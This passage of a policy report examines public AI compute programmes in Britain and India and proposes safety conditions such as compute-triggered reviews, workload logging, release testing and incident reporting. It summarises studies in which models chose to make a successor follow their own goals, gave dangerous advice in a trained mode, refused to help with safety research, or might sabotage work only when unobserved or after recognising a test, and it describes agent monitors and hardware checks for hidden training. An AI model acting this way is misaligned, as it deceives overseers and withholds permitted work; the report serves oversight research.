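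The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether the successor will follow the official specification or the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any training as a chatbot. The second column covers topics the team had written no documents about.

| Training text | Topics covered by the invented documents | Other topics |
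|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Most of the benefit remained after chatbot training. When the researchers also told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. It also scored about four points lower on average on general ability tests.

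Each full training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, the size of one Rapid Access grant. By the rule of thumb, each run needed 2.3 × 10²² operations, and all of Isambard-AI could have supplied those chip-hours in under four hours. At the rental price used earlier, one run would cost about $112,000, which is little for an AI company but a lot for a small research group. Tice and colleagues say they could not have done the work without Isambard-AI and two other supporters, but they don't say how much each supplied.

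The models were weak, and picking one of two answers is very different from carrying out a deception. The work is still good evidence that evaluators and independent researchers need chips, because the researchers had to control everything the models read from the start of training. They could not have done that with any level of access to a finished commercial model.

AISI gave the same group access to Isambard-AI for a later study, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters on documents describing harmful behaviour as part of a special mode, marked by an invented word. They then trained it to give dangerous advice in that mode and tested it outside it. It gave such advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model not trained on the documents. However,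 simply telling the model during training that it was supposed to give bad advice worked better. The results also did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters.

### Chips or access to the models?

Sceptics reply that outside evaluators lack access to the leading companies' models more than they lack chips. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their main models private, so nobody can run those models on Isambard-AI without their agreement.

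*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how AISI placed four closed models, including a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. AISI found no sabotage, though the preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research. It also warned that the models might have realised they were in a test, or might sabotage work only when confident they would not be caught. More computing power in Britain would not have given AISI access to the preview, and AISI would need Anthropic's agreement to look inside the model for signs that it had recognised the test.

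Evaluators of closed models need a lot of computing power. AISI found in 2026 that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more compute, so a test with a low compute limit can understate what a model can do. But a closed model normally runs on its developer's chips or its cloud provider's. The evaluator therefore needs a budget or free credits from the company, and a public supercomputer helps only with supporting work, such as running other models to grade the answers.

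Open-weight models weaken the sceptics' case, since the best of them are only months behind the best closed models. An evaluator with enough chips can download one, remove its safety training, retrain it and study its inner workings without asking the developer. Companies rarely allow outsiders to do this with closed models. University researchers usually lack AISI's early access to unreleased models, so open-weight models are often the only capable systems they can study this way.

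The more important shortage therefore depends on the task. To check whether a company's next model is safe to release, a government first needs the company's cooperation. Researchers studying how training makes models dangerous, or what someone could do with a downloaded model, mainly need chips. Public compute strengthens oversight by supporting this research, but it gives AISI no power over a company that refuses to share a model.

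Public machines also make evaluators less dependent on the industry for hardware. Meese (2026), in *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia*, reports that Nvidia donated computing power for AI research in Britain in October 2026. Such gifts are useful, but Nvidia also makes AI models, including the one in the second Geodesic study.

### AISI and other users' projects

AISI decides which projects run on its own track, but has no published role in reviewing other projects. UKRI's guidance for the open access call gives AISI no part in the assessment and does not require anyone to send it worrying applications. UKRI shares the applications with the government department, so an official could pass one to AISI informally.

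Sovereign AI likewise chooses the users of its own track. In April 2026 it gave the London start-up Cosine 500,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI to train a coding model, according to *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026). The fund's investment arm also secured an option to join Cosine's next funding round, so the fund may soon have a financial interest in the model's success. Models that write good code can often find security flaws too, though there is no sign that Cosine's model is dangerous. AISI has the expertise and the time on Isambard-AI to test the model, but the published rules do not require Cosine to offer it for testing.

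If AISI took part in routine approvals, reading hundreds of applications would take staff away from testing the most capable models, and researchers might be less open with an institute that could take away their computing time. AISI could avoid most of these problems by reviewing only the few projects with large grants or sensitive subjects. Its reviewers would also need to understand safety research, because both Geodesic studies deliberately trained models to behave badly.

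## India's subsidised chips from private providers

India's government pays part of the bill when approved users rent AI chips from private companies, whereas British researchers mostly use machines that universities own and run. The scheme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about ₹104 billion. It spreads compute by making AI chips affordable to more people and enabling more Indian companies to make a business of renting them out.

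### How the subsidy works

The government approves cloud companies through bidding rounds. In each round, companies offer an hourly price for each type of chip, and those that want to join have to match the lowest bid, according to the IT ministry (MeitY) press release *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Approval lasts 36 months. The government pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill, and the user pays the rest. Before the first round, the government lowered the minimum turnover for bidders so that smaller firms could bid, Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* reports.

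IndiaAI's official price list, the *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, lists eight H100s at ₹1,224 an hour in March 2026, or ₹153 per chip. A 40 per cent subsidy reduces that to ₹92, about one US dollar. A minister gave parliament the same price in July 2025, according to Lokmat Times (2025). The government's Press Information Bureau puts the average for all types of chip at about ₹65.

In March 2026 another minister told parliament that the scheme had "onboarded" 38,231 chips, a term that includes chips companies have promised but not yet installed (Lokmat Times, 2026). By June 2025 the government had approved 34,333 chips, but companies had installed about 17,300, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. In August 2026 the government told parliament that the scheme had 15 providers and 237 approved projects, according to ANI's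 *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported 14 providers two months later and said the government was adding 10,000 chips.

Researchers, students, startups, small firms and public bodies can apply. IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?* sets experience requirements for each group. For example, a researcher qualifies with five papers that have at least five citations each, or with 150 citations in total. A startup needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹5 million in yearly revenue or ₹10 million in funding. These requirements would stop most shell companies, but none of them covers what an applicant wants to build.

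Applicants log in to an online portal with a government digital identity and submit a proposal covering their technical approach, the expected impact and the chips they need. IndiaAI approves requests for less than 5,000 chip-hours automatically and sends larger ones to a committee that decides once a month. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 7 × 10²¹ operations in 5,000 hours. That is too few to train a large model, but far more than researchers needed to remove the safety training from Llama 2.

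### More users and more suppliers

So far the scheme has added few users. In February 2026 the portal had just over 300, with 15,114 chips in use, according to Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), which attributes this to slow approvals. The 237 projects in the August reply had permission to use 9.3 million chip-hours in total, which the whole pool of 38,231 chips could supply in about ten days.

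The effect on supply may prove larger. The approved companies include parts of big groups, such as Jio Platforms and Tata Communications, and specialists such as Yotta and E2E Networks. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* places their data centres in six cities.

India also has state-owned supercomputers, which work quite differently. The rules of the National Supercomputing Mission (2025) give the institution that hosts a machine 60 per cent of its time and outside users 20 per cent. A committee at each site approves access, and outside users have to submit a detailed proposal. The institution that reads the proposal also runs the machine, so its staff can notice if a project does something else. In the IndiaAI scheme a government committee reads the proposal and a company runs the chips. To make the same comparison, the two would have to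 share their records. (The government has also ordered a machine of its own for Delhi, roughly equal to 1,100 H100s if its makers count operations in the same way.)

Indian users have not taken up all the private providers' chip time, so the government is likely to encourage the providers to sell the rest at commercial rates to anyone in the world, officials told Business Standard. The providers asked for this because they need the income. In the latest bidding round, the government will also buy five years of chip time in advance and pass it on to applicants, much as EuroHPC plans to do at the gigafactories.

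This matters for oversight because the portal vets only subsidised users. The figures from early 2026 imply that subsidised projects were not using about 23,000 of the chips. If these were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. They are of different types and spread across more than a dozen companies, so no customer could easily use them that way. But the scheme has helped build a commercial industry, and the ministry has no part in approving its unsubsidised customers.

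### Sarvam's grant

The government chose Sarvam AI, of Bengaluru, as the first startup to build a national language model. Sarvam won against 66 other applicants and was to get 4,096 H100s for six months, according to IndianStartupNews' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. The Swiss team behind Apertus used the same number of chips at its peak, but Sarvam's grant totals about 17.9 million chip-hours, three times what the main Apertus run used.

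Yotta supplied Sarvam's chips for ₹2.47 billion, of which the subsidy covered ₹987 million, or 40 per cent, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The same article quotes an insider who said that the state pays the full cost for companies building foundation models. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government was set to receive a stake in return for the subsidised compute, in a funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. The other 60 per cent of the bill is about $16 million, or 1.1 per cent of that value, so the state may be paying it in exchange for equity. The state would then own part of a company whose models its safety officials might need to test.

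Sarvam has launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The August reply to parliament gives these sizes but no token counts, so any estimate of training compute needs an assumption. If the larger model used all its parameters for every token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus did, the rule of thumb gives:

6 × (1.05 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) = 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

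That is just under the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. If the model used only a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total would be about 9 × 10²³. Many recent models of this size work that way, so the lower figure may well be more accurate.

At 40 per cent of peak speed, the grant of 17.9 million H100-hours allows at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that used the whole grant on one model could pass the European threshold but would reach only a quarter of California's. It would not have had to tell anyone in India, because India has no such threshold.

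The August reply does not mention safety tests of Sarvam's models or of any others the scheme has paid for. Sarvam may still have done some, since developers usually publish test results with the model. The portal's application steps do not require any, so the company could decide what to test unless its separate agreement with the state requires tests. There is little reason to think these particular models are dangerous, since Construction World describes their strengths as Indian languages and reading documents.

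### What the government can see

IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, a public table of allocations, lists the applicant, the organisation, the number and type of chips, the provider, the subsidy and the length of the project. Anyone can use these details to calculate the maximum number of operations a project could perform. The table would also show if a project was split between several providers, as long as it used the same name each time. It gives more detail about hardware than most public programmes publish, but it does not list the project's purpose or the model it produced.

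The table has no column for the type of work either. Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, cites a consultant, Abhijeet Kate, who estimated that training takes about 80 per cent of chip-hours, while more than 60 per cent of the startups that ask for chips want them for inference.

The official totals are also hard to reconcile. The table lists ₹13.3 billion in subsidy allocated so far, which would buy about 87 million H100-hours even if the state had paid the full list price. That is nine times the 9.3 million in the August reply. The reply's figure is smaller than Sarvam's grant alone, so it probably leaves out the national models. An estimate of the scheme's compute based on that figure would miss most of the total, including the largest training runs.

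Every cloud company and data centre must also identify its customers, whether or not it takes part in the scheme. *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), issued by India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, requires them to record each customer's verified name and address, its ownership, the dates of hire and the purpose. They must keep these records for five years after the customer leaves, and keep system logs in India for 180 days.

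These checks go further than anything the United States has adopted. The American proposal of 2024 targeted foreign customers, while India's rule covers all customers and requires them to state what the service is for, though "software development" is enough to satisfy it. The rule doesn't require anyone to add up chip-hours, and the records stay with the provider unless CERT-In orders it to hand them over to prevent or respond to a cyber incident. That term could cover an AI model that hacks other systems, but it would be harder to apply to one that gives advice on pathogens.

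India's rule on hacking is stricter than California's. Companies must report unauthorised access to computer systems within six hours of noticing it, even if nobody is hurt. A company in India that suffered an attack like the one on Hugging Face would have to report the break-in, but it might not identify the model behind it.

India's AI safety institute has the best reason to use all these records, but it is not yet fully set up. The government announced it in January 2025, and it was still "being established" in July 2026, according to *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). The portal's published procedure does not give the institute a role in approving projects or a copy of the proposals.

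India has no general AI law. The IT ministry issued AI governance guidelines in November 2025 (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026), but guidelines cannot by themselves force a cloud company to hand over its records. In October 2026, the minister promised to publish a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

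### Watched without a say

The Indian government defends the scheme partly as an answer to concentration. Its Press Information Bureau argues that in many countries a few corporations hold the advanced AI infrastructure and so influence "who gets to innovate". Oversight is a further argument for such a scheme in a country with little compute of its own. If Indian startups and universities rent from American cloud providers, the United States decides what those providers must record, whom they must report and when they must cut a customer off. The identity checks that the United States proposed in 2024 would have applied to every Indian customer. Indian voters had no influence over them, and the Indian government would have had no right to see the results.

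The American export order that led Anthropic to shut off two models in June 2026 made this worry more concrete. A company in Mumbai that had built a product on one of those models could do nothing about the shutdown. If it had run an open-weight model on chips at Yotta instead, the order would not have affected it.

India's scheme reduces this dependence but does not end it. The chips come mostly from American designers, and the US government could restrict future sales, but chips already delivered would keep running. The records also stay in India, where Indian courts and regulators can access them. That access helps oversight only if someone in India uses it, and at present no safety body reads the records.

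Critics of spreading supply reply that a regulator can supervise three large clouds more easily than fifteen companies of very different sizes. Large clouds have compliance departments and long experience of foreign regulators. A small data centre may have neither, and CERT-In (2022) had to give small firms extra time to meet its record-keeping rules. A provider with fierce competition and many idle chips also has a reason not to question a customer who wants a thousand chips.

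Foreign sales strengthen this objection. Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips, and developers who want to avoid checks, could turn to small providers abroad, and several Indian ones will soon be seeking customers. India would have a record of these buyers' names and stated purposes, but nobody would compare records across providers.

The objection is weaker for subsidised users, because they all go through one portal however many companies supply the chips. The fifteen providers are also few enough for the ministry to inspect, and it already has a contract with each. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY told Singh that India should give its subsidised chips to a few deserving developers, because scale matters so much at the frontier. That would also make the recipients easier to monitor, but it would give up much of the wider access that the subsidy is meant to provide.

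## What a public programme would need in order to keep safety visibility

The Indian scheme collects names, chip-hours and stated purposes, but no safety body reads them, and the American, European and British programmes have much the same gap. To close it, a programme could start with the records it already keeps. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that a compute provider can play in oversight. A securer protects models and data from theft. A record keeper stores information on who used how much compute. A verifier checks customers' claims about who they are and what they are doing, and an enforcer cuts off customers who break the rules. The paper is mainly about commercial clouds and frontier developers, and the roles look different for a public body that has already read an application from each user.

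### The four roles in public hands

Security is probably the hardest of the four for a public provider. Heim and colleagues judge that ordinary data-centre measures, such as guards, firewalls and separating customers' data, are good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. A university supercomputer also has to give researchers from many institutions access, so an attacker has more accounts to try.

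Record keeping is much easier. Heim and colleagues call it highly feasible because providers need usage records to send bills and fix faults. Six commercial providers told them in interviews that they often also collect detailed technical data, such as how busy the chips are and how much data passes between them. A public provider can collect the same information and keep it with the research proposal.

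That proposal also helps with verification. A provider can tell roughly what type of work a customer is doing and how much compute it takes without reading any code. But it cannot currently tell which data went into a model, or whether the developer tested it, without looking at the customer's files, which cloud companies have promised not to do. A public programme can ask for this information, because applicants expect to describe their methods, and then check the technical records to see whether the answers are plausible.

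Public programmes can already enforce their rules. In an answer to a parliamentary question about copyright, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the British government said that every user of the AI Research Resource signs a binding access agreement, and that the host can investigate suspected breaches and suspend or end access. The same powers would work for safety conditions if the agreements contained any.

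Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer that belong to the same company have a reason to hide problems from regulators. They suggest outside inspections or whistleblower protections. The Swiss centre that both hosted and helped release Apertus was in a similar position, so a public programme also needs someone outside it to inspect the records.

### Eight possible conditions

A programme could attach eight conditions to its compute. Most of them exist somewhere in some form.

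| Condition | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|
| Identity checks | NAIRR applicants name their whole team; Indian applicants log in with a government digital identity |
| Review triggered by a project's total compute | An Indian committee reviews larger requests, though not for safety |
| Workload logs | Hosts keep usage records; Indian data centres must keep system logs for 180 days |
| Capability tests before release | The Apertus team ran some by choice; the AI Act requires them for systemic-risk models |
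| Protection of weights | The AI Act requires it for systemic-risk models |
| Incident reports | California, the EU and India require some by law |
| Coverage of fine-tuning and inference | The AI Act covers modifications that use more than a third of the original compute |
| Legal route to a safety body | No published rule in the American, European, British or Indian programme |

Identity checks would need the least new work. The programme would confirm the identity and affiliation of each team member, including anyone who joins later. For the few largest projects, it could apply what banks call enhanced due diligence and also ask who funds the work and who would own the model.

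The main objection is privacy. Heim and colleagues expect few privacy problems from their scheme because it covers a handful of large companies, and data protection law mostly protects individuals. A public programme, however, would serve individual students and academics, so it should collect only the data it needs and set a date for deleting it. Identity checks also do not show what a model can do, so they are useful mainly in combination with the other conditions.

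### A review at 10²⁴ operations

The idea that larger grants should bring more scrutiny is older than most of the programmes. Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, advised the British government to ask for more evidence of responsible practice as a project's allocation grew. The government's review left this out. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, called the omission a missed opportunity and again proposed that users with large allocations must show responsible use or accept outside scrutiny. Public programmes now examine large requests more closely than small ones, but mostly to judge scientific merit and avoid waste.

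To add a safety review, a programme would keep a running total of each project's compute across all the machines and cloud credits it supplies. Once the total passed a set level, a reviewer would ask further questions. Suppose a project gets 2,000 H100-class chips for 60 days:

2,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 2.88 million chip-hours

2.88 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 utilisation ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations

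This is 41 per cent of the AI Act's threshold and 4 per cent of California's, so the project would cross neither. The compute would still cost about $16 million at the rental price used earlier, and could train a model with 46 billion parameters on as much text as Apertus was trained on. If efficiency improves sixfold a year for two more years, the same amount of compute could be enough to match a model that takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today.

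A trigger at 10²⁴ operations corresponds to about 700,000 chip-hours. The project uses 48,000 a day, so it would reach the trigger on day 15, with three quarters of its allocation left. The reviewer could then ask:

1. Is the team training a model from scratch or modifying an existing one, and if so, which?
2. How many operations does it expect to use in total, including on machines outside the programme?
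3. Does the training data include biological sequences, or material on attacking computer systems?
4. Which dangerous abilities has the team tested for so far, and what will it test before release?
5. Who can copy the weights now, and does the team intend to publish them?
6. What has changed since the application?

The team had to request the whole allocation in advance, so the programme could ask nearly all of these questions before training. Asking again on day 15 is useful because by then there is a partly trained model to test. The running total matters most for projects that grow after approval, as Apertus did when its developers extended the training run.

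The review should not normally interrupt training. Leaving 2,000 chips idle would waste about $270,000 a day at the same rental price, and the team could answer the questions while training continues. The programme would need the power to pause the project, but should use it only if the answers are worrying or do not arrive.

Few projects would need a review at present. By mid-2024 the NAIRR pilot had allocated 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations on the machines that CSET analysed, enough for at most three projects to reach the trigger. The 237 Indian projects approved by August 2026 shared 9.3 million chip-hours, so at most 13 of them could have reached it. A European gigafactory with 100,000 chips, however, would perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so EuroHPC would have to complete its review before a project of that size started.

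The figure of 10²⁴ is meant to pick out few enough projects for a small staff to handle. No law uses it, and there is no evidence that danger begins there. The programme would have to revisit the figure as machines grow and training methods improve.

Adding up compute across machines should be fairly simple within one programme. According to the trade association techUK, Britain plans a single entry point called AIRRPORT, through which users would submit jobs and move work between its public supercomputers. The same system could keep a running total of the compute used, but for machines outside the programme it would depend on what applicants declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, finds that providers' billing data already covers the main things a regulator would want to know, but leaves out privately owned machines and gives no total across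 providers.

The trigger would also miss some of the most worrying projects. A biological model at the old American threshold would need only a tenth as much compute, and removing a downloaded model's safety training would need far less. The programme would need to identify these projects by subject, for example by asking every applicant whether their work involves pathogens, offensive hacking or weakening a model's refusals.

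### What to log and what to publish

A shared supercomputer already has software that assigns chips to each job and records who submitted it. The operator can convert the chip-hours into operations or read counters in the chips that record the work done. Converting chip-hours is less precise, but Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total compute sets an upper limit on any single training run. If a project has used 10²² operations altogether, that total is enough to rule out a large run.

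Identifying the type of work is harder. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs could distinguish between ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubt that it would do as well in a working data centre, because the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Even 95 per cent might not be enough. Suppose ten out of 1,000 jobs are large training runs, and the software correctly classifies 95 per cent of them and 95 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 59 jobs as large training runs, about 50 of them wrongly.

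*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that electricity data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics, and university supercomputers run all three. A public programme would do better to have users label their own jobs, then use the technical data to find labels that look wrong. A person should check each suspect label before anyone reports it.

Two papers describe stronger checks for cases where the inspector does not trust the operator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data centres keep a registry of their workloads, and that a data centre trusted by both sides rerun part of a declared job to confirm that it took place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes receipts that would show how much compute each job used without revealing its contents. If the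 receipts added up to the data centre's full capacity, there would be no capacity left for a hidden training run. An operator could also use the receipts to show that a set of chips had run only scientific simulations.

Some of these checks might not need the operator's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a chip. A model that had learned the current patterns of idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods in which the chip was secretly training, including when the experimenter tried to disguise it. The method depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. Research clusters do not need such checks yet, since the government that pays for a machine can usually inspect it. The checks would become useful if another country wanted proof of what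 a public gigafactory was running.

The most detailed current proposal for logging is aimed at the largest AI companies. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for a company to show how it divides its compute between research, safety and customers:

1. The company logs every workload, with the person or account responsible, the type of chip, the time and the chip-hours. For research, it adds the code and datasets. For inference, it adds the model and the number of tokens.
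2. It converts the chip-hours of different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sorts the work into research that makes models more capable and everything else. It also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research.
4. An independent auditor checks the result.

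*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen) proposes slowing AI development by shifting compute away from capabilities research, and argues that nobody could verify such a slowdown without records of compute use. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) extends the argument to most other safety rules, since a company could break almost any of them on chips that nobody was checking. An auditor therefore has to confirm both that the visible compute is used as the company says and that there is no hidden compute. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. In the blog version of their paper, they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

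Anthropic has begun to publish such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. The company included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). It estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, and AI-driven research about 12 per cent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company cautioned that the 6 per cent does not measure its total effort on safety, because safety research often needs less compute than training a leading model (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

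These are the company's own estimates, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. Its securities filing is stronger evidence because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that, according to the filing, most of an $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Dean and Larsen want companies to move their compute disclosures into documents like this filing, starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires.

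A research cluster could easily adopt most of the first step. It already logs the user, the chips and the time, and it could add fields for the name of any existing model and the main dataset. The common unit would also be useful, since a project may use several types of chip. It would be more useful to sort projects into training from scratch, fine-tuning, inference and work unrelated to AI than by whether they make AI more capable. The latter would not help much, because much academic AI research does so openly.

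A quarterly table of projects would let outsiders see which kinds of work are growing, and publishing totals every two weeks would be excessive for a university. The table could resemble the list of allocations that India already publishes, with these categories added. The programme could ask its auditors to compare a random sample of entries with the machine's logs, but it could not show that its users had no hidden compute, because they can rent chips elsewhere.

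### Tests, weights and incidents

A condition on release would require a team to test its model for dangerous abilities before posting the weights. It could apply to projects above the compute trigger and to smaller ones in sensitive subjects. The programme or a government institute would supply the tests, because few university groups have experts in both biological weapons and hacking. The programme could also set aside compute for testing. One per cent of the example project's allocation is 28,800 chip-hours, more than Geodesic used for any one of its full training runs.

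Testing would delay publication, and a reassuring result could still be wrong, since models sometimes recognise that they are in a test. Testing a weak model would also waste effort. A team training from scratch already records pretraining loss, and could use it to decide which models need a full test. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds, so a team that uses a lot of reinforcement learning should run the tests whatever the loss.

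The test results are useful only if someone can still act on them. Until testing is finished, the team should keep the weights in restricted storage and record who copies them. This takes little effort and protects against carelessness, though it would not stop a foreign intelligence service. If a test finds a serious problem, the team could offer the model through a hosted service instead of publishing it. Heim and Anderljung recommended that a public compute programme build such a service. Users would send requests to a model on the programme's machines, and the host could refuse dangerous requests. They give the example of a drug-discovery model that can also identify toxic molecules. The host could block any result above a set level of toxicity.

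Hosting has drawbacks. Someone has to pay for the chips as long as people use the model, outside researchers cannot examine it as freely, and an office with confidential documents may not want to send them to a government computer. Publication is still the better choice for most university models, but hosting makes sense for the few whose tests give a specific reason to hold back the weights.

Incident reports would cover stolen weights, an unexpected dangerous ability, or an agent that reaches systems it had no permission to use. The team would tell the host within a day or two, and the host would tell the safety body. A programme sets its terms by contract, so it could also ask for reports of near misses, which laws such as SB 53 mostly leave out. Reporting would take little effort, but researchers may not report incidents if they fear losing their compute. Programmes could promise that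 nobody will lose an allocation for promptly reporting an honest mistake. They would also need to exempt approved safety experiments in which a model is supposed to misbehave.

### Fine-tuning and inference

A rule that counts only a project's own compute would classify a fine-tuned frontier model as a small model. The programme could correct this by asking for the name of the original model and adding that model's training compute to the project's. A team that uses 10²² operations to modify a model trained with 10²⁶ would then be classified as working with a 10²⁶-operation model.

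Applied strictly, this would cover a large share of academic AI projects, because so many start with a downloaded model. Most of these projects are harmless, such as those that teach the model to summarise medical notes or speak a minority language. The programme would only need to record the original model for every project, and ask further questions when a project aims to weaken refusals or improve skills in sensitive subjects. Applicants could lie, but commercial clouds do not ask their customers about this at all.

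A count of chip-hours already partly covers inference, because it includes every use of the chips. But it does not show whether a thousand chips are translating documents or running AI agents that try to break into computers. Anthropic deals with this by monitoring what its agents do. IT之家 reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002 per cent of them. A second system marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people read the 50 or so with the highest priority.

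A university could not afford a system like that, and its researchers would reasonably object to someone reading their transcripts. A simpler condition would be that autonomous agents run without internet access unless the project requests it and explains why. Operators already measure how much data enters and leaves a cluster, so they could look for unexpected outside traffic without reading its contents. The large-scale web crawling on the Swiss supercomputer shows that this check would be worthwhile even when users mean well.

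### A legal route to a safety body

A safety body can use the records only if it has a right to see them. Heim and colleagues stress that data protection law limits the use of personal data to purposes with a legal basis. An office that collects names to allocate computing time may therefore be unable to share them with an AI safety institute, even if both belong to the same government.

The simplest solution is a clause in the access agreement that names the safety body that can receive information and states what the programme may send and when. This might include projects above the compute trigger, worrying test results and incidents. The safety body could also ask for a particular project's records if it had evidence of a problem. A law would be stronger, because it could require the programme to cooperate and the safety body to reply, but the clause could take effect with the next round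 of grants.

Researchers may worry that immigration or intelligence services will get the information. The clause should therefore forbid the safety body from sharing it unless another law requires it to, and the programme should publish how many requests it receives. No agreement can rule out a later change in the law, which is another reason to delete old records.

The route also needs a working institution to receive the information. Britain's AI Security Institute already has the expertise, but its counterparts elsewhere would need more staff, compute or authority. Of the eight conditions, this route deserves priority because the clause is easy to write and, without it, safety experts would not see most of the other information.

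### Objections to conditions on public users

Many academics will see a safety review as a threat to academic freedom. A government that can question a project because the model might be dangerous could also delay work that embarrasses it, such as a study of its own use of AI. This risk is real, but public programmes already choose projects by subject and merit, and universities already review experiments on people and animals. The best protection is to narrow the reviewer's task. The criteria should be public and limited to serious physical or cyber harm, the safety body should advise while the programme decides, and researchers should be able to appeal. Whittlestone and colleagues similarly argue that focusing oversight on the few high-risk uses of compute lets everyone else work without interference.

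Identity checks could also lead to discrimination against foreign researchers. At least one American national laboratory already excludes citizens of certain countries from its supercomputers. Nationality is a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous. A programme can apply the same compute trigger and ask the same questions of everyone, and reserve extra checks for people or organisations named on official sanctions lists. This would not help researchers whom the law or the host's rules exclude, but the programme could at least offer them a machine with fewer restrictions.

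The administrative work would be hardest on small teams. Heim and colleagues warn that new requirements can keep out smaller organisations and strengthen the largest companies, whereas public compute is meant to do the opposite. A NAIRR proposal is at most three pages long, so even one extra page would be noticeable. The duties should therefore grow with the grant. Most applicants would answer three or four short questions about the original model, the subject and any related work elsewhere. The full review would begin at about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $3.9 million at the earlier rental price. A team with a grant that large can spare a few days to answer questions about it.

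The reviewers' time is a harder problem. A few specialists shared with the safety body could review a dozen large projects, but there might be far more sensitive projects below the trigger. The programme would have to start with a narrow list of subjects and widen it only if the reviewers could keep up.

Strict terms might also drive users to machines that nobody watches, and there are plenty of those. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Someone who leaves a public programme for a commercial cloud no longer has to provide a proposal, progress reports or a list of team members.

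How many projects would leave depends on what it would cost them to rent chips elsewhere. The project in the example would need about $16 million to rent the same chips, so its team would almost certainly accept the review. A student who needs 5,000 chip-hours could rent them elsewhere for about $28,000, and many smaller projects could move for a few hundred dollars. Light terms for small grants therefore help safety as well as researchers, because they keep more people on machines where a project has a name and a stated purpose, and where someone can call the team if a problem appears.
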